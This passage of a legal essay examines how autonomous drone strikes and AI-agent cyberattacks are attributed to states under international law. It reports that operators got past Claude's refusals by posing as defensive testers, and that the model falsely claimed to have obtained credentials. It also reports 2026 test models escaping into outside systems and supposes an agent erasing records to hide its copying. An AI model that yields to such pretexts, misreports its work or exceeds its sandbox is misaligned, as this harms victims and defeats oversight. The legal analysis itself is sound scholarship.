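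The one argument the government could make is that it did not cause a strike nobody could foresee, since in 2007 the Court described a state with effective control as the cause of the wrongful acts. But the Court's test concerns the operation in which the violation occurred, so unpredictability should matter for attribution only when the drone leaves that operation altogether, for instance by flying on to another town. Otherwise, unpredictability affects control of the outcome, and so whether the attack was a breach.

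Autonomy may even increase the supplier's control, because a government that writes and updates the drones' software may control them more reliably than it could control the fighters who launch them. A drone whose software excludes a city will normally stay away from it, whereas a militia can ignore an order to do so.

### Iran, Hamas and the case for overall control

Zigane gives Hamas as an example of an armed group using AI-enabled weapons "supplied mainly by Iran". Her source is a Belgian newspaper article published three days after the attack of 7 October 2023. She does not say which weapons these were or what the AI in them did. She prefers the overall control test because it is easier to show that a state helped a group to plan than to show that the state directed a particular violation.

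Even under the overall control test, however, the October attack might not be attributable to Iran, because Iran may have played too small a part in Hamas's wider military planning. Maddocks describes Hamas as an "ally of convenience" that has other income and has always guarded its operational independence from Iran. Some news outlets reported that Iranian officers helped to plan the attack over several weeks. If they were also closely involved in carrying it out, she argues, Iran could have had effective control of that one operation without overall control of the group. The evidence of such involvement is thin. The American Secretary of State said at the time that he had seen nothing to show direct Iranian involvement, and a Hamas official said that "the implementation was all Hamas".

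*In Search of Lost Crime* (Rowe 2025) makes a fuller case for overall control. Rowe wants the International Court to adopt that test for armed groups in armed conflict and keep effective control for everything else. Like the *Tadić* judges, he relies on an armed group's chain of command. He adds that sponsors keep their contacts with armed groups hidden or vague, so victims can rarely prove that a sponsor controlled a particular operation. He expects governments to be more careful about backing armed groups if they have to answer for what the groups do.

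Some of his precedents are weak because the International Criminal Court and the Special Court for Sierra Leone were deciding only whether wars were international. Two of his other examples are more useful. A UN working group attributed acts of the South Lebanon Army to Israel in 1999, and a 2020 Red Cross commentary endorses the test "including for the purpose of attribution".

His point about evidence needs adjusting for networked weapons. A government that updates drones or approves their missions creates records, and investigators may recover some of these from wreckage, as the Ukrainians recovered code from the Russian drones. But the most useful records would be on the government's servers.

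A government that merely sells drones to an armed group does not have overall control of it, so the International Court's objection that the overall control test stretches responsibility too far makes no difference in that case. The objection is much stronger for a government that also helps to plan the group's campaign. Under the test, that government would be responsible for all the group's unlawful strikes, including those carried out with another country's drones or with software that the group had altered against the government's wishes. Rowe answers, as *Tadić* did, that states are already responsible for soldiers who disobey orders. That answer is convincing for a militia that a government more or less runs, but not for a group that follows the government's advice only when it chooses to.

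Rowe also suggests that the Court was worried about the use of overall control outside armed conflict. This is hard to accept, because the Court rejected the test in a case about a wartime massacre. The Court would therefore still have to change its mind to accept the test only in armed conflict.

### Companies that build, update or operate weapons

If a company's staff fly drones or choose targets for a state under contract, a claimant should look first to Article 5, which doesn't require proof that the state controlled the company. Maddocks considers combat to be clearly a public function, and a contract made in accordance with domestic law can provide the legal power that the article requires. The state is not responsible for what the same company does while guarding a mine for a private client.

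Covert arrangements are harder to bring within Article 5 because governments that hire fighters secretly rarely pass laws authorising them. Maddocks thinks the article's current wording probably excludes Iran's proxies for this reason, and she wants courts to accept other evidence that the state authorised them. *Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?* argues that customary law already goes further and makes a state responsible whenever it employs a company for functions that only governments perform. If courts accept neither view, the claimant has to rely on Article 8 and prove that the state instructed or effectively controlled the fighters. More than one state may be involved. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on PMSCs* (2025) considers whether violations in Mali by the Russian forces Wagner and Africa Corps are attributable to Russia, Mali or both.

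A company that only designs and sells a weapon is not exercising governmental authority, and selling to a state does not put the company under that state's control. A victim does not usually need to attribute the company's conduct to the state, because the state is responsible for its own decisions to buy and use the weapon.

AI makes it harder to separate selling a weapon from helping to use it. Mouratidi (2026), in *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies Compared to Other Privatisation*, explains that the models now in use do not learn on their own in the field, so people must keep monitoring and retraining them as the conflict changes. An army is therefore buying something closer to a service. Some governments want to take over all maintenance after the sale but admit that they lack the expertise. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), from the Swedish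 peace research institute SIPRI, also predicts that armies will rely on suppliers' advice while using the systems.

Even so, an engineer's update rarely changes the result. If he lowers the confidence threshold at which the software labels something a target, and soldiers then use it to attack a bus, the attack is still the army's. His own conduct matters if the contract lets him choose targets or launch attacks, which would bring him within Article 5. It would also matter if the army told him to make a change that was itself unlawful, because he would then be acting on the state's instructions under Article 8.

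Whether the engineer or his employer is guilty of a crime is a separate question. *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats it as a matter of complicity under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court.

### What suppliers owe without attribution

The government in the example could break the law with its first delivery, as the United States did by arming and training the contras. Sending only money would not violate the ban on the use of force. Such a claim also fails if the government of the country where the group is fighting has consented. Maddocks notes that Iran did not violate the ban by helping militias in Syria, because they were fighting alongside the Assad government with its consent.

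Complicity is a less useful claim against a state that supplies an armed group. Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act, and Maddocks thinks Iran is probably responsible under this rule for the drones it gave Russia. The article does not cover help to armed groups, so Iran would not be complicit under it if it gave the same drones to the Houthis in Yemen. The International Court of Justice hinted in 2007 that a similar rule might apply to armed groups, and Austria took that position in 2013 on arms for Syrian rebels. Maddocks thinks it is too early to call this rule customary law.

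Arms-transfer rules apply earlier, when officials decide whether to approve a delivery. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids its parties to authorise a transfer of the weapons it covers if they know that the recipient would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. Exporters must also assess the risk of serious violations. The treaty lists conventional weapons such as combat aircraft and missiles, but it has no specific provision on software updates sent to a drone the group already has. Mouratidi points out that export controls apply to military AI in principle, through the Wassenaar Arrangement among exporting states. In practice, officials must deal separately with algorithms, training data and models that may come from civilian companies in several countries.

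Zigane argues that other states may also respond by suspending exports of autonomous weapons and their components, or by cutting off the digital infrastructure the weapons need. UN experts called in February 2024 for an end to arms transfers to Israel for use in Gaza. Zigane finds governments reluctant to restrict weapons that use AI, partly because of their alliances and the money in the arms trade.

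Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to respect the laws of war and "ensure respect" for them. The Red Cross reads this as a duty to bring all parties to a conflict into compliance, including those a state has no connection to. Many governments, including the United States, reject that reading. Maddocks proposes that the duty should apply when a state supports a group and can influence it, and that states with more influence should have to do more. She bases this on the Court's reasoning about the duty to prevent genocide.

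On her reading, remote updates and an unused abort button would matter a great deal. A government that can see where the drones strike and can change their software has knowledge and influence. If the government learned that the drones kept hitting markets, and it continued to send updates without correcting the fault, it would breach its own duty even without effective control of any strike.

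## Cyber operations by AI agents on a state's behalf

A break-in to a computer network may be harder to trace than a drone strike, which leaves wreckage and usually happens between known adversaries. An AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks of many steps by itself, adds another link to trace between the break-in and whoever wanted it. A victim state has to prove that a particular agent carried out the break-in, that particular people were running the agent, and that those people were acting for another state. The control tests concern only the last of these. The first two are matters of evidence, known as technical attribution.

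Governments also publicly blame each other for cyber operations, which *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) calls political attribution. This has no legal effect by itself. According to the London think tank Chatham House, by March 2026 no government had explicitly linked such an accusation to a breach of international law, and no international court had heard a dispute about a cyber operation. The claims below about AI agents are therefore partly inferred from cases about human fighters.

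### Which test applies to cyber operations

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* uses the effective control test, as Samuli Haataja explains in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). A state has effective control if it "determines the execution and course of the specific operation". In the manual's example, a state hires a software company, helps direct the building of hidden weaknesses into a program, and uses the program's updates to attack another state. Merely giving hackers malicious software that they later use is not enough.

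Chen and colleagues, a group of Chinese and European lawyers, call this the majority position and list the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland among the states that hold it on cyber operations. For the minority position, they cite the Red Cross's 2025 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, which supports overall control for organised armed groups. They think overall control could become a special rule for cyber operations if enough states accept it, but that this has not happened yet.

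Chatham House goes further, describing overall control as generally sufficient where the law of armed conflict applies. The International Court of Justice is unlikely to agree, given its judgment on Srebrenica.

The choice between the two tests matters less if a claimant can rely on a different part of Article 8. Kubo Mačák, in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility*, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate grounds for attribution. His best evidence is that the Commission's drafting committee changed "direction and control" in an earlier draft to "direction or control" because it did not want to require both.

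On his reading, a single order can amount to instructions. If a government tells a university's IT department to knock a particular website offline, the attack is the government's act. A general appeal to patriotic hackers is not enough, nor is a goal shared by the hackers and the government. Direction requires a continuing relationship in which the state guides people subordinate to it, though it need not order each act. Threats or payments can help prove such a relationship.

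Mačák uses Stuxnet as an example of direction. Investigators widely attribute this malicious software, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. Separate teams reportedly wrote parts of it without knowing its overall purpose, and some may have been criminal groups working under contract. He thinks the guidance they received counts as direction because it was too continuous to be instructions and too distant to be control.

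The text and drafting history support this reading, but Maddocks found no state practice or case law that does. Stuxnet does not supply that practice, because no state has formally accepted responsibility for it. If a government pays a small firm to run AI agents and tells the firm every month what it would like to know, a claimant could reasonably plead direction, but it would be risky to plead only that.

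### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its model Claude. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

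Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign needed perhaps four to six critical human decisions. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

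The small share of human work doesn't weaken the case for attribution, because the law sets no minimum and people still made the decisions that matter most under Article 8, namely whom to attack and whether to go ahead. The evidence connecting the intrusions to Claude is unusually good because the work passed through Anthropic's systems. It is harder to connect the accounts to particular people, and those people to a state. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not publicly identify the people behind them. It expressed "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored, without naming a Chinese agency or publishing the evidence for the connection.

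"State-sponsored" could describe several legal relationships. If the operators were serving in a military or intelligence unit, Article 4 would make the campaign China's act, regardless of who approved it. Chatham House gives Unit 61398 of the Chinese army as an example of a hacking group that is a state organ. A claimant would need evidence of the operators' employment, such as personnel records or intercepted messages. If they worked for a private contractor, Article 5 could apply only if Chinese law had empowered the contractor to do this kind of work for the state.

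Failing that, the claimant would have to prove instructions, direction or effective control. An official order to break into a named ministry would be enough, even if no official supervised the work. Without such an order, the claimant would have to show that officials controlled the operation, for instance by making or approving the four to six decisions and being able to call it off. A general request for information about the chemical industry would not amount to control. Because human involvement was concentrated in a few decisions, a claimant who had the operators' messages would have few exchanges to examine. Anthropic's published account does not show whether any official took part in those exchanges.

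Anthropic also found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams for longer-term use. If those teams belonged to an intelligence agency, the handover would suggest that the operators were working for it. But an agency can buy or accept stolen access without having ordered the theft, so the handover would not prove that the agency controlled the original intrusion.

Under the *Tadić* overall control test, the claimant would not need to prove that China directed each intrusion. It would still need to show that China helped to plan the group's operations in general, and the public record lacks evidence of that too. The group would also have to be the kind of organisation that *Tadić* covers.

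Even if a state fully proved attribution, it would still have to show that the operation breached an international obligation. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, and governments disagree about when entering a computer in another state violates that state's sovereignty.

### A Russian case from 2026

Reuters's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that people in such operations were often overseers rather than hands-on operators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for the automated work.

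The published evidence for a state link is somewhat stronger than in the Chinese case. One operator spoke Russian, the methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage, and Anthropic's findings were consistent with public reports connecting the operation to Midnight Blizzard. The American and British governments have identified that group as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. If they are right, and if these operators belonged to the group, the operation would be attributable to Russia under Article 4. Language and targets alone would not establish attribution, since a private group that sympathised with Russia could speak the same language and choose the same targets.

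### Can *Tadić* reach a few people running many agents?

Mačák thinks a state that gave hackers malicious software and chose targets with them would probably have the overall control that *Tadić* requires, but not the effective control that *Nicaragua* requires. But *Tadić* covers only groups with a military type of organisation, and he thinks hackers very rarely have a chain of command and a set of rules.

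AI agents make it harder to show the kind of organized group that *Tadić* requires. Anthropic found individual operators running campaigns against many victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. A unit of a hundred hackers might have had the commanders and discipline the test looks for, but three people with a hundred agents do not, so a claimant would instead have to prove that the state gave specific instructions or publicly approved the operation afterwards.

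One could argue that the agents are themselves the organisation. In the 2025 campaign, a central program divided the work into tasks and assigned them to subordinate agents, an arrangement that somewhat resembles a chain of command. The *Tadić* judges' reasoning about hierarchy would then apply to software at least as well as to militiamen.

The analogy fails because the overall control test is meant to let a court attribute the acts of many people to a state that dealt mainly with their leaders. If agents are tools, their intrusions are already the acts of the few people running them, so counting the agents as members adds nothing. The claimant still has to connect those people to the state. Replacing a hacking unit with software could therefore take an operation outside this looser test, even if the state's role in planning it stayed the same.

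### When an agent goes beyond its task

Haataja argues that people still control autonomous software, but they do so in advance, by giving it a goal and deciding what it can do. If a state had effective control of a group when the group programmed and launched the software, the software's unforeseen effects are also attributable to the state. In his example, a state instructs contractors to sabotage one uranium plant, and their software also damages a plant in a third country. The state is responsible for both attacks because the second resulted from how the contractors designed the software to carry out their mission.

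He also claims that software cannot act outside its instructions because it cannot act contrary to its programming. This claim fits Stuxnet better than it fits a modern AI agent. Developers train such a model on data, and users give it instructions in ordinary language, which it can misapply or ignore. In the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes falsely told the operators that it had obtained working credentials, which nobody had asked it to do.

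Most of Haataja's conclusion holds, because it rests on the conduct of the people using the software. But his argument makes attribution too easy when a state has only given instructions. Suppose a government tells contractors to copy a ministry's emails, and their AI agent also erases the ministry's records. A court would have to interpret the instructions to decide whether the erasing was incidental to the mission, and the government could argue that it had asked only for copying. That argument would be weaker if the agent erased the records to hide the copying, and weaker still if officials had effective control of the operation.

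Attribution is simpler when people divert the agent. The *Tallinn Manual* considers a company under a state's control that breaks into a server in a third country during an operation. Using the server to complete the operation is attributable to the state, but stealing data about a business rival from it is not. An intelligence officer's private use of a government hacking tool is harder to classify. The officers in *Caire* used their barracks and their official status, whereas software has no outward sign of official status. Haataja suggests that servers known to belong to a government could give the same appearance of authority.

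Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that states should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable effects of the AI tools they deploy, even when nobody can explain a tool's behaviour. He includes harm from inadequate testing and from well-known ways of manipulating such systems. This is a sensible approach to breach because it stops a government from using the model's opacity as an excuse, but foreseeability should not become a condition of attribution. When an on-duty army officer launches an AI agent, the operation is the state's act whether or not its results were foreseeable.

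### AI developers and tests that escape

A developer does not act on a state's behalf merely because the state's hackers use its model. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work, but the operators got around this by claiming to do defensive testing for legitimate security firms. Anthropic's power to close their accounts gave it control over a machine, but did not make Anthropic or the United States responsible for what the operators did.

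In 2026, AI companies' models entered outside organisations' systems during company tests that went wrong. No state had directed these acts, so they were private conduct, and no rule of attribution would make them acts of the company's home country. A state does not control a particular test merely by regulating the company or buying its products. The victims' claims would be against the companies under domestic law.

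If a government had commissioned the test, a contract to attack a simulated network would not authorise attacks on real ones. But the company could argue that the escape was incidental to the work it was told to do, and a court would have to decide whether a known risk of escape was part of the mission.

If a government laboratory or intelligence agency ran the same test itself, the intrusion would be the state's act under Article 4, even if a private company had built the model or the staff thought the network was a simulation. The staff's mistake would matter only if the obligation required intention, and Haataja notes that a violation of sovereignty does not. The government could still argue that a brief entry that caused no damage violated no obligation.

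### Proof and the risk of blaming the wrong state

A state that establishes attribution and breach may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that the law permits to make a wrongdoer comply with its obligations. They must be proportionate and cannot involve force. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country itself acts unlawfully.

The International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges, but outside court there is no agreed standard for how sure a government must be before it attributes a cyber operation to another state. Chen and colleagues disagree among themselves. The Chinese members think a state needs evidence that meets some threshold before it retaliates, while the European members say a state retaliates at its own risk. Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, and Brazil says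 the difficulty of proof is no reason to lower the standard. No state that has published its views accepts a legal duty to disclose the evidence behind a public accusation.

Investigators used to treat a complex operation as a sign of a well-funded state. AI agents remove that clue, and Anthropic now says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible. The company could investigate these campaigns because the operators used its service. Hackers who run a freely available model on their own computers would leave no records with a developer.

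Some writers nevertheless want a looser test, because governments can easily keep their dealings with hackers below the level of effective control. Proposals include overall control and a still weaker "soft control". Peter Margulies, an American law professor, proposed "virtual control", under which a state that had funded or otherwise supported a group would have to prove that it was not responsible for the group's attack. Chatham House adds that the existing tests date from a time when few besides states could supply a proxy's weapons, whereas hackers can now buy their tools cheaply. This counts against a looser test as much as for one, because if hackers need less from a state, its support is weaker evidence that it was behind what they did.

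Mačák objects that a looser test would make unfounded accusations easier and could escalate conflicts. A strict control test requires evidence about the particular operation, though it cannot stop investigators from misidentifying the hackers. Under Margulies's proposal, a payment unrelated to the attack could force an innocent government to prove it was not responsible while its accuser prepared to retaliate.

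For now, Mačák would fall back on due diligence, under which a state answers for failing to act against hackers on its territory. Most states that have published positions on cyber operations consider this duty binding, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept it as customary law. Its supporters have not settled whether the state must have known about the hacking or whether the duty also applies when it should have known. It is also unclear whether the state must prevent attacks or only stop those under way.

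A victim state that relies on due diligence can still retaliate against the wrong state. France and Switzerland have said that a breach of the duty can justify countermeasures, so the victim still has to identify the right territory. With AI agents there may be several possibilities, because the operators, the rented servers and the company running the model can all be in different countries. But the victim can begin by asking each government for help. A government that investigates and shuts down the servers has probably met its duty. If a government refuses despite good evidence, the victim has a claim based on that government's own conduct.
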